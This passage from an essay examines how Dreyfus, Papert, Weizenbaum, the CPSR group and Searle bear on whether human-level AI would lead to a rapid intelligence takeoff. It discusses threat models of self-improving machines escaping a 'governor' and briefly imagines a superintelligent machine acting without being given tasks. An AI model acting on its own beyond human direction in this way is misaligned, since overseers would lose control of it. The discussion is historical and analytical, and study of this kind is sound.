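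### The "spiral of acceleration"

Dreyfus quoted two versions of the takeoff claim in his introduction. One comes from Minsky's October 1968 editorial in *Science Journal*. Minsky thought people might soon learn how to make machines work on improving their own ability to solve problems. Past a certain threshold, this could lead to a "spiral of acceleration", and it might be hard to perfect a reliable "governor" to restrain it. Minsky described the same mechanism as Good but was less certain of the outcome and more worried about control.

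The other is from a *Life* magazine article of November 1970 about a robot called Shakey. Several computer scientists had predicted that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to fifteen years and would reach genius level a few months later. The prediction gives both a date for human-level AI and a speed for its improvement afterward, and either could be wrong without the other.

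Dreyfus complained that philosophers and theologians were arguing about the meaning of thinking machines without first asking whether machines could manage elementary skills such as reading simple sentences. He didn't discuss the speed or whether Minsky's governor would hold. He then turned to three predictions Simon had made in 1957: within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

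The record on chess and mathematics was poor. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program in 35 moves. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby had praised a program for finding a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Pappus had the same proof around AD 300. Dreyfus wrote that, fourteen years after Simon's predictions, people were warning that "it may soon be difficult to control our robots".

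This is a reasonable reply to the *Life* scientists' date, because people should be slow to believe researchers' fifteen-year predictions when their ten-year predictions have failed badly. But Simon's failed predictions were about when machines would reach certain abilities. They are not evidence of what a machine would do after passing Minsky's threshold, because no machine had come near it. Dreyfus rejected the premise of conditional takeoff, that people will build human-level AI, and did not say whether takeoff would follow if they did.

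He returned to superintelligence much later in the book, after arguing that human nature is not fixed. Christianity, for instance, had made possible a kind of love that the Greeks did not have. He thought another such change might be coming, because people were starting to see themselves as digital devices. They might come to treat their actions as the product of fixed values and their skills as sets of rules, until they fitted "the inflexible calculations of disembodied machines". He concluded that the risk was "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings".

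Weizenbaum had a similar worry about the human self-image, and it is worth taking seriously whatever machines can do. But Dreyfus's contrast depends on his case against AI. He says that people may become like machines because machines cannot become like people. If his case fails, the passage gives no reason to stop worrying about superintelligent computers, and a society could face both dangers at once. People who had learned to think of judgment as calculation might be more willing to hand decisions to such computers, although Dreyfus doesn't make this point.

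### Does it help to deny that intelligence is a continuum?

Dreyfus might seem to have a better answer elsewhere in the book. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had placed their programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, with human ability further along. They said nobody had shown any insurmountable hurdle between the two. Dreyfus replied that researchers were "hypnotized by the assumption that thinking is a continuum". He thought the areas of intelligent behavior were discontinuous and the boundary was near. If there is no single scale of intelligence, perhaps it makes no sense to talk of machines moving rapidly up it.

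Dreyfus's discontinuity lies between formal activities, at which computers already did well, and nonformal ones, at which they failed, so it is a reason not to expect better theorem provers to become conversationalists. But a machine that matched people in everything would already have crossed it, and Dreyfus described no further boundary that would stop machines just above the human level. He also thought that digital computers were better than people at manipulating symbols, and that a person and a computer together could do what neither could do alone. His views therefore imply that a machine with human judgment and direct use of a fast computer might well do better than an unaided person.

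His classification does suggest a more limited doubt. Someone has to choose how to represent a problem before a program can search for the answer. Dreyfus called this a creative act and thought computers could not do it because they have no needs. If designing better machines takes many such choices, a program that excels only at formal tasks may not be able to improve itself very far. This counts against a takeoff that starts from something like a chess program, but not against one that starts from a machine with human abilities, since that machine could make the choices too.

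Dreyfus could also have argued, though he never did, that a takeoff would be slow. If intelligence depends on having a body and growing up in a culture, the designers of an improved agent might have to raise it before they knew whether it was any better, and each generation could take years. That would be an objection to the *Life* scientists' "few months", but it would fail if artificial agents could grow up faster than people or copy what others had learned.

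### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky on MIT's robot project, wrote the longest early answer to Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) responded to the report on alchemy and the papers that followed it, not the 1972 book. Papert objected to Dreyfus's arguments but said he had no interest in debating the conclusions, which his "maiden Aunt Agatha" believed just as firmly.

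His main complaint was that Dreyfus treated his own inability to think of a method as a reason to believe that there was none. Dreyfus had written, for example, that each word in a sentence helps to fix the context and the context helps to fix each word, so a computer would go round in a circle. Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y, and each unknown depends on the other. Adding the two gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A program can handle "x" as a definite symbol before x has a definite value.

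The reply refutes the claim that mutual dependence is a vicious circle. It is weaker against the regress of contexts in the 1972 book, because whoever wrote the equations had already decided which quantities matter. The man at the races first has to notice that the death of a jockey's mother is relevant. Papert did not claim to have solved this problem. He agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that deal with speech, vision or language, but denied that Dreyfus had explained why it was hard.

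A section of the memo headed "Superhuman Intelligence" addresses an earlier comparison Dreyfus made between machines and humans. Dreyfus had argued that a finite machine cannot examine an infinite number of possibly relevant facts, and that if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert pointed out that any human will also sometimes do worse than another intelligent human. He thought Dreyfus was switching between two meanings of "intelligence". Dreyfus's proof worked only if the word meant an infinite, infallible intelligence that no person has, but his criticism of AI relied on the ordinary meaning.

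This is a fair criticism of the argument as Papert quoted it. In the book, Dreyfus compares the machine with a person "to whom the same information was available", which excludes cases where the person does better only by knowing more. But a person with the same information can still overlook something, so an occasional failure by the machine would not show that it lacked ordinary intelligence.

Despite the heading, Papert was not discussing takeoff. Neither he nor Dreyfus asked whether human-level AI could lead to an ultraintelligent machine of the kind Good described. Such a machine would not have to be infallible, and a proof that no machine can consider infinitely many facts would not rule it out.

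Papert also attacked the boundary between the areas. In his early report, Dreyfus had put checkers with the simple games, partly because he thought a program could explore every possibility to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven. Even with five per position, twenty moves give about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would take about three years to examine them. In the 1972 book, Dreyfus mentions checkers among the complex-formal activities instead. The change suggests that the line between simple and complex games is mostly a matter of size, so faster machines and better methods could move it. Moving it would not affect Dreyfus's more important line, between formal and nonformal activity.

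Dreyfus's report had said that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later paper was in press, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting. Papert thought that a statement only about existing programs could not also be evidence for a permanent boundary.

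Papert thought the main obstacles to a mildly intelligent robot were money and people. He believed intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and ways of operating on it. An intelligent program would therefore have to be large, and the small experiments of the 1950s and 1960s could show very little about what digital computers can do. He distinguished these practical limits from gaps in current theory and from absolute limits, which hold for every finite machine. He thought Dreyfus had mistaken the ordinary difficulties of a young science for an absolute limit.

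### Later statements

Dreyfus continued the argument for forty years. He reissued the book in 1979 and again in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Between those editions, he and his brother Stuart wrote *Mind over Machine* (1986), during the boom in expert systems. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, his overall argument is that expertise depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes that nobody yet understands. If so, a program built from an expert's stated rules leaves out most of what makes the person an expert.

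By the late 1980s many researchers had returned to neural networks, which consist of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted this approach with symbolic AI and described the field as "back at a branchpoint". A network does not need a programmer to list the relevant facts, so the regress of contexts does not apply to it in the same way. The brothers were more sympathetic to networks than to symbolic AI, but they thought intelligence belongs to a whole organism living in a culture, and that networks, too, had a long way to go. This doubt is about how much progress remained, so it is weaker than the claim that adult intelligence cannot be programmed at all.

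In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) discussed researchers who had tried to learn from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main sources for the idea that people always find themselves already involved in a situation. In the subtitle, he proposed fixing such AI by making it "more Heideggerian". He was still criticizing particular ways of building AI and suggesting what a better approach would need.

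In his last major statement, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) returned to takeoff, by then called the singularity. He took the name of the fallacy from Bar-Hillel. It means treating an early success as the first step towards a goal without knowing whether that path leads there. Dreyfus applied this to AI's repeated early successes, and he thought the excitement about the singularity reflected a wish to escape bodily death. He may be right about some enthusiasts' motives, but those motives have no bearing on whether takeoff would follow from human-level AI.

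Dreyfus could have used the fallacy to answer the question of what would follow if AI succeeded. Improving itself once, or five times, doesn't prove that a machine can keep doing so, and in Chalmers's halving series every step succeeds while the total gain stays small. Dreyfus instead used the point against the belief that AI was on its way to human intelligence, as he had used Simon's predictions in 1972.

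## Joseph Weizenbaum and the critics of military AI: harm without superior machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, like Dreyfus, thought that people understand each other because they have lived human lives. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could program a computer with adult intelligence, but Weizenbaum thought computers might become very intelligent and that people should still refuse to give them certain jobs. His main objection would apply even to a machine that worked perfectly, though readers often count him among those who thought AI impossible.

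In the 1980s, a group of computer scientists criticized military AI because they expected it to fail when the armed forces were relying on it. Their argument, like Weizenbaum's, does not depend on machines surpassing people.

### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT, where he wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program held typed conversations, and its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who lets the client do most of the talking. Berry explains in *The Limits of Computation* that ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, some ranked above others, and used a rule attached to the keyword to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually mean someone in particular. So if a user typed "I think everybody laughs at me", ELIZA could ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

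Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. The program therefore needed none of the everyday knowledge that Dreyfus thought nobody could write down.

People confided in ELIZA anyway. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* retells Weizenbaum's favourite example, in which his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum was alarmed that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

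*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Weizenbaum moved the debate from whether machines can be intelligent to how easily computers mislead people. These questions are largely independent. People may overrate a weak program today and build a strong one later, so ELIZA's success at fooling its users is not evidence that AI is infeasible.

### No bound on intelligence

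Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). After McCarthy reviewed it unfavourably, *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) quoted two passages from the book to show what it had said about feasibility. On page 210 Weizenbaum had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could, at least in principle, attain, and on page 198 that it would be wrong to argue that computers cannot do something "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance". He chose and shortened these extracts for his own defence, so they may leave out qualifications, but the first is hard to read as a claim that AI is impossible.

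Even so, several readers have taken Weizenbaum to set a limit on what machines could do. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) wrote in a review that Weizenbaum prophesied that machines would "NEVER" emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree. According to The New Republic, the book's central question is whether human thought is entirely computable, and Weizenbaum's answer is an unambiguous no. Some sentences in the book do sound as if they set such a limit, such as "Man faces problems no machine could possibly be made to face".

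These sentences are compatible with page 210 if they are about the kind of intelligence a machine can have and page 210 is about the amount. A machine might never think about grief as a widow does and still be better at chemistry than every chemist. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) was more careful than Lederberg on this point. He took Weizenbaum to be arguing that the capabilities of computers and people are "not coextensive", which leaves open that computers could have more of some abilities. A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* also describes Weizenbaum's position correctly: he "does not attack possibility of AI", only its use in some situations.

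Weizenbaum thought that computers are unable in principle to ask "value laden questions", as he put it in a 1985 interview quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*. He feared that people would turn social and political problems over to computers and that nobody would then ask the most important questions.

Weizenbaum therefore thought human-level AI impossible if the term means a machine that understands every human concern as a person does, but he did not rule out a machine that only matches people in most intellectual work.

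### Why machine intelligence would be alien

Weizenbaum's reason for expecting a difference in kind was that a machine would have a different upbringing. He was willing to say that a computer could be "socialized", meaning that it could acquire knowledge from its own experience of the world. The argument, on pages 210 to 213 of the book, runs roughly as follows:

1. What an intelligent being understands depends partly on how it was socialized.
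2. A computer's socialization must differ from a human being's.
3. So a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence with respect to a certain range of human affairs.

Weizenbaum thought the second step so obvious that even asking about it was ludicrous. The step is plausible, since a computer has no childhood and no parents. But a difference in upbringing isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because people also understand others whose lives have been very unlike their own. A childless judge can decide a custody case, and a doctor can treat an illness the doctor has never had. Weizenbaum would have to show that a computer differs too much from a person to have this kind of understanding, however much it learns about people.

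Lederberg disliked much of the book but found this part persuasive. He agreed that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of having been human, or "of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that anyone would offer machines that experience, so he expected many realms to remain uniquely human.

Weizenbaum still held this view more than twenty years later. In an interview with Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, from around the end of the 1990s, he imagined an intelligent machine that moved like a human being and looked uncannily like one. He said it would still never be human, because it would have a different history. He may well be right, but that doesn't show that the machine would be bad at understanding human beings.

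### Tasks that computers should not have

Weizenbaum argued that because computers would be alien, people should not give them certain tasks. Buchanan reconstructs his reasoning from two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. On this reading, it is therefore wrong to use computers for work that requires understanding human problems and empathizing with them.

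Weizenbaum meant this to hold even if the computer gave the right answer. Berry quotes a passage from page 227 in which Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that they may even reach some "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared such a computer to a sophisticated way of flipping coins. A judge who decided cases by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but a convicted defendant would still have good reason to complain.

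The comparison to a coin works only if the computer's reasons are as irrelevant to the case as a coin is. Buchanan thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show how it reasoned from the problem to the solution and answer questions about its assumptions. If a defendant could read those reasons and find them sound, Weizenbaum would have to say what was still missing. He would presumably answer that only someone who has lived as a person can give such reasons honestly, which brings the dispute back to socialization.

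Buchanan also doubted the first premise. He pointed out that it is sometimes good to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Treating someone as "less than a whole person" is therefore not enough to make a use of computers wrong.

Weizenbaum also had a weaker argument, which depends on the state of the technology. He wrote that because nobody yet had a way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Progress in AI could remove this objection but not the one on page 227, because he had already allowed that the machine might decide correctly.

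### Psychotherapy

Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's clearest case of a task that people should sometimes do but computers should not. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had seriously proposed giving part of a psychiatrist's work to programs like ELIZA. Weizenbaum had assumed that helping someone cope with an emotional problem required first sharing in that person's experience of it, largely through empathy, something ELIZA plainly did not do.

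That criticism is about ELIZA and might not apply to a better program. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum made an objection that applies to any program. He feared that therapy by computer would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. Surgeons, he said, must keep a psychological distance to cut into living flesh, and many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He thought a patient should never be in a situation that encourages this view.

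McCarthy had asked what could be wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He believed that computer therapy would spread an image of what it means to be human, and that this image would do too much harm to human culture.

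The example of lobotomy shows that removing a patient's symptoms is not enough, which McCarthy could accept. The claim that computer therapy makes patients see themselves as objects is a psychological prediction, and Weizenbaum offered little evidence for it. The reactions to ELIZA give him little support, because they show people treating a program as a person, and he needed to show that people come to see themselves as objects. He might have replied that treating a program as a person leads to this, because someone who accepts a program as a companion has already lowered their idea of what a companion is. That is possible, but he would need evidence for it as well.

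### Speech recognition

Weizenbaum's other main example was a machine that recognizes speech. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes summarizes the two kinds of work that Weizenbaum said scientists should refuse. The very thought of the first kind should disgust a civilized person, and Weizenbaum's example was connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. He put speech recognition in the second kind, which anyone can easily see will have irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects.

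A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *And finally …* lists his objections: the system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and listening machines might monitor telephones. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum said that the project's chief sponsor saw it as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield".

Weizenbaum supported his fear of surveillance with a *New York Times* report of August 1975. According to the newspaper, the US National Security Agency was eavesdropping on virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the country and sorting them by computer. Weizenbaum inferred that telephone calls were exempt only because computers could not yet recognize speech. There might also have been legal or financial reasons, but the agency would probably have wanted a machine that could sort calls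 as well.

A speech recognizer could work without understanding anything about the people it recorded, let alone being as intelligent as they were. The better it worked, the more harm it would do. The objection to machine therapy is instead about what the patient loses by not having a human therapist.

Lederberg complained that Weizenbaum feared machines that could interpret speech "while denying their feasibility". The two views are consistent, just as someone can doubt that AI will succeed and still accept that takeoff would follow if it did. But doubting that the machines are feasible makes the danger less urgent, and Weizenbaum was asking scientists to give up the work immediately.

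Lederberg made a better objection when he argued that speech recognition might make wiretapping irresistible but might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Buchanan thought that Weizenbaum's second test would forbid almost anything interesting, because research on energy, communication or transportation also has side effects that nobody can foresee. Weizenbaum admitted that his judgments had no moral force for anyone else and asked scientists to consult their own consciences. Buchanan replied that the public cannot make informed decisions about research unless scientists give reasons for stopping or continuing it.

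### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's reply

Weizenbaum answered McCarthy's critical review under five headings, each a "main point" that McCarthy had found in the book. The table follows that reply, so it gives McCarthy's side as Weizenbaum reported it.

| What McCarthy took the book to say | Weizenbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot reason as powerfully as people | He set no limit on a computer's reasoning power, but its intelligence would be alien to some human affairs |
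| There are tasks that computers should not do | Yes, this really is a main point |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of life | Science, or any other system of thought, gives an impoverished view when people treat it as the only legitimate one |
| Science is not the only or even the main source of knowledge | He asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his own father was |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | He would call very few people bad, but thought the Department of Defense "on the whole bad" |

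Weizenbaum was right about his own book on the first point, which matters most here. The sentence on page 210 contradicts the claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. McCarthy's mistake is understandable, because a reader who sees "no machine could possibly" may well remember a limit on machine intelligence. Lederberg came away with a similar impression.

McCarthy read the book correctly on the second point and seems to have been right about the fourth too, since Weizenbaum defended that view instead of disowning it. On the third, he treated a complaint about relying on science alone as a complaint about science itself, and he was half right about the fifth.

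They also disagreed about particular sentences. Weizenbaum denied having said that people should give up on a problem if nobody has solved it in twenty years, and quoted page 198 as evidence that he thought the opposite. He also denied having said that the Defense Department was paying for speech recognition to snoop on telephone calls. He had said that the department wanted it for the battlefield, and had added his own prediction that governments and other large organizations would use it to snoop, which is different from saying that the department was funding it for that purpose.

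Weizenbaum's reply is weaker on dehumanization. He called it "simply a statement of fact" that treating an individual as less than a whole person dehumanizes them, but the claim is either a definition or a moral judgment, and Buchanan's example of voting shows that it needs defending.

Weizenbaum objected most strongly to McCarthy's suggestion that his book's ideas came from the "new left", the radical politics of the 1960s. He compared this with calling people "commies". Whether or not McCarthy's label was fair, the politics of an argument don't determine whether it is sound. At the end of his reply, Weizenbaum wrote, "No wonder we talk past one another."

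### Does setting no bound grant takeoff?

A critic who sets no limit on machine intelligence can still deny that there will be a takeoff. The critic can't argue that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, but takeoff also requires a rapid rise, and intelligence could grow slowly without limit. If machines improved by the same small amount every fifty years, they would eventually pass any given level without a takeoff.

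Weizenbaum's sentence also leaves out Good's mechanism, in which machines take over the design of machines. Someone can believe that intelligence has no upper bound in principle and still expect people to do the hard work of raising it at every stage.

The claim that machine intelligence would be alien does not, however, count against takeoff. Weizenbaum thought computers could not understand human matters such as grief, love and justice, but designing a faster processor does not obviously require understanding them. Good's argument mainly requires a machine that is excellent at engineering, and such a machine could still be hopeless as a therapist.

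Weizenbaum came closest to the subject in his conversation with Pörksen, who mentioned Minsky's remark that people could be happy if future robots kept them as pets. Asked whether people should be afraid of such superior machines, Weizenbaum said they need not be. He thought the machines, if they were possible at all, would come only in the distant future, after many more generations. His answer leaves open how fast machines would improve once they arrived. He also saw little point in arguing with people like Minsky about technical feasibility, because he thought it was a losing game that only encouraged new and perhaps equally undesirable developments.

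Weizenbaum worried about the idea of human beings that such forecasts spread. Minsky had called the brain a "meat machine", and the roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to copy human minds into robots. Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family had fled Nazi Germany when he was thirteen, said that the Nazis had legitimized mass murder by portraying Jews as vermin. He thought that people who learn to see each other only as machines will find it easier to be cruel, and even to accept the end of humanity. Dreyfus's fear of "subintelligent human beings" was similar, although Weizenbaum emphasized cruelty more.

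Lederberg thought history contradicted this, because the most savage tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism, had held that life has a special spark and that one people or creed had more of it than others. This is a good reply to the claim that mechanistic ideas are the main source of cruelty, but a weaker reply to the claim that they could become a source of it.

Unlike Dreyfus's view, Weizenbaum's does not depend on AI failing. He told Pörksen that human dignity should not depend on how machines perform, at chess or at anything else. So he could have accepted all of Good's claims and still made the same complaint about the image of man.

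Weizenbaum's practical advice, "They ought not be given such tasks," is meant for people who still decide what machines do. It would have been less useful for dealing with a machine whose intelligence was both unlimited and alien to human concerns. Such a machine might not wait for someone to give it a task, and Turing had already suggested that machines could take control. Weizenbaum's book mentions both traits within a few pages of each other, but his advice does not deal with a machine that has both.

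### Critics who expected the machines to fail

Weizenbaum also worried about machines that people trust without understanding. Berry quotes his warning, from page 236 of the book, that people could no longer understand, or do without, the computer systems meant to "help" them make decisions. In a 1972 article, Weizenbaum had written that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody could effectively challenge it.

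Buchanan thought competent managers could deal with this by learning the basis of a program's decisions and staying willing to override them. That advice is sensible for an office or a hospital but harder to follow in a nuclear war, where a manager may have a few minutes or no time at all.

This situation troubled Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981 because they feared nuclear war. One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computerized American defence system. The group modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility because the doctors had shown that professionals could take a moral position and still speak as experts.

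CPSR opposed two American military programmes. The Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983 and nicknamed "Star Wars", was to develop automatic defences against Soviet missiles. CPSR described it as an armed early warning system that "would respond instantly to attack". In 1984 CPSR also published an assessment of the Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid for military AI. According to Finn and DuPont, CPSR held that neither programme should go ahead because both were likely to contain software errors.

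Others took the same case to a wider public. In June 1985 *The Atlantic* published Jon Jacky's "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute". In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky writes that he believes it was the first popular magazine article to explain that software would be a serious problem for missile defence. The software engineer David Parnas also attacked the plans for missile-defence software in a set of essays that year.

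For most of the sceptics discussed so far, a doubt about feasibility was a reason to worry less, since a machine that nobody can build cannot hurt anyone. For these critics it was the reason for alarm, because the government might build the system anyway, put it in charge of weapons and find out too late that it did not work. Their argument needs three premises:

- The software will probably contain serious errors.
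- The armed forces will deploy it and rely on it despite the errors.
- When it goes wrong, nobody will have time to correct it.

Even a low error rate would be worrying under these conditions. Suppose a warning system judges a thousand times a day whether the country is under attack, and is wrong once in a million judgments. It will make a mistake about once every three years. That may be tolerable if an officer checks each alarm before anyone fires, but if the system itself responds instantly, one mistake could start a war.

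The second premise is the least certain, because armies test their weapons and sometimes cancel those that fail. ELIZA gives it some support by showing that people readily credit a program with more understanding than it has. But a general relying on a missile shield risks much more than a secretary confiding in a chatbot, and has far more reason to check that it works. Pressure from the arms race or from contractors would be a more direct reason to expect deployment. Some present-day critics of AI make a similar argument about commercial pressure.

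None of this bears on takeoff. Good was writing about a machine better than people at everything, while CPSR was writing about machines not good enough for the work the government had in mind. Someone could share CPSR's alarm whether they accepted conditional takeoff or thought takeoff absurd. But the alarm here cannot be judged separately from the doubt about feasibility, because that doubt is one of its premises. If engineers could show that the software was reliable, this particular reason for alarm would disappear.

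According to Finn and DuPont, CPSR's members debated whether to argue that such work was morally wrong or to make a purely technical case. In its general statement of 1982, the group had deplored weapons that contribute "less to our security than to our common peril", and a weapon can do that even when it works as designed. The technical argument made the best use of the members' expertise and was harder to dismiss as politics. But it also gave the government an obvious reply, which was to spend more money to make the software work.

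## John Searle and Roger Penrose: what arguments about minds imply for machine power

John Searle and Roger Penrose both argued that running a program is not enough to make a mind, but their arguments have different implications for what a computer could do. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined a program whose answers nobody could tell apart from a person's, and argued that it would still understand nothing. Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, argued that people can do some mathematics that no computer will ever do. A computer could therefore outperform people at everything even if Searle is right, but not if Penrose is.

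### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle distinguished two views of AI. "Weak" AI is the view that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and he had no objection to it. "Strong" AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states.

His example was the work of Roger Schank at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. Suppose a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said such a program understood the story.

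Searle imagined himself doing what the computer does. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions, or that he is giving them answers. Eventually the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

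The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the reasoning in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle explained the second premise by saying that a program deals with symbols only by their shape, so it has "only a syntax but no semantics". He thought this would be true of any program, however complicated. His doubt was therefore about what is possible in principle, but it was narrow. He denied only that anything could understand solely because it was running the right program. He said that machines can obviously think, because people are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers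 as a brain. Such a machine might not need to be made of neurons.

### The systems and robot replies

The most common reply was that the man in the room is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole system does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To those who might say that a "subsystem" in him understood it, he replied that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

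The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block thought the memorized program would be more like a second person in the same head. If someone asks Searle in English where he lives and what he had for breakfast, he will give his own answers. If someone asks him in Chinese, he might describe a different home and breakfast without knowing it. Since those answers don't come from his beliefs or memories, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands them. This weakened Searle's argument but didn't prove strong AI, because there might still be no one who understands the answers.

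The robot reply is that people learn what a hamburger is by seeing, handling and eating hamburgers, so a computer's symbols might acquire meanings in the same way if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough to give them meaning. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and sending out some that move the arms. He doesn't know that they do this, and to him they are still only shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that another kind might work.

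Dreyfus had also thought that bodies matter, but he expected a program without a body to give the wrong answers. Searle supposed that the answers would be right, even when his opponents proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. He imagined water pipes in place of the neurons, with the man turning valves until the correct Chinese answers came out. He denied only that the man or the pipes understood the answers.

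### Performance without understanding

Searle and his opponents therefore disagreed about understanding but assumed the same outward behaviour. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, note that Searle was very clear that his thought experiment doesn't limit how well an AI can perform.

Good's argument for takeoff depends on machines performing well enough to design better machines. Suppose the people outside Searle's room switch from questions about restaurants to questions about computer design. If the answers are as good as those of the best Chinese engineers, the computers they build from those answers will work, even though the man in the room has no idea he has been designing anything. He would be far too slow to be useful, but he stands in for an electronic computer that could run the same program much faster, and the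 computers it designed could run the program faster still.

An older example supports the same point. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written out as instructions for a person to follow. That person doesn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves. They can still beat an opponent, whether or not following the instructions counts as really playing chess.

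The Chinese room is not evidence for takeoff either. Searle assumed a perfect program for the sake of argument, as Turing had assumed thinking machines, and gave no reason to believe anyone could write one. The program he imagined also performs no better than a native speaker. If "human-level" means performing as well as people do, someone who accepts Searle's argument can still accept or reject conditional takeoff.

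Understanding could still matter in practice if machines that lack it are harder to make perform well. Armstrong and colleagues drew a prediction like this from Searle's intuitions. They imagined two teams trying to build a machine that can pass for a person, one by ordinary programming and the other from brain-like parts. If only the second machine can really understand, and understanding is easier to produce than to fake, the second team should be more likely to succeed. They thought it was too early to judge this prediction. It also doesn't address what would happen after either team succeeded.

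### What Searle said in the 1980s

Searle's 1980 paper is about what a program can understand and does not discuss what would happen if machines surpassed people. He took his case to radio in November 1984, in the BBC's Reith Lectures. The second lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle 1984), considered whether scientists could create a digital computer with thoughts of its own. Searle later summarized the argument in an exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith. He said it showed that running a program is not enough to guarantee that a computer is conscious, not that "a computer can't be conscious".

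One of Searle's remarks from this period does concern performance. *Some reflections on the 1984 Reith Lectures* (Cook, 1986) reports a radio discussion in which he tried to explain what minds are for, if physical processes in the brain produce all our behavior. Searle said evolution could have produced mindless zombies, but they would have lacked a certain flexibility and power of discrimination. His evidence came from Wilder Penfield's work with epileptic patients, one of whom had driven all the way home during a seizure, while unconscious, but had gone through every red light.

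If consciousness makes that much difference, machines without it might be too clumsy to design their own successors, and Searle would have had a reason to doubt takeoff. This is hard to reconcile with the Chinese room, where the lack of understanding makes no difference to the answers. He could have held both views by saying that people can imagine the perfect program but will never manage to write it. But the evidence from Penfield is weak. Cook pointed out that parts of the patient's brain were not working properly, which could explain the ignored red lights without appealing to the loss of consciousness. The example also gives little reassurance about danger, since an unconscious driver who ignores red lights can hurt people.

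### The review of *Superintelligence*
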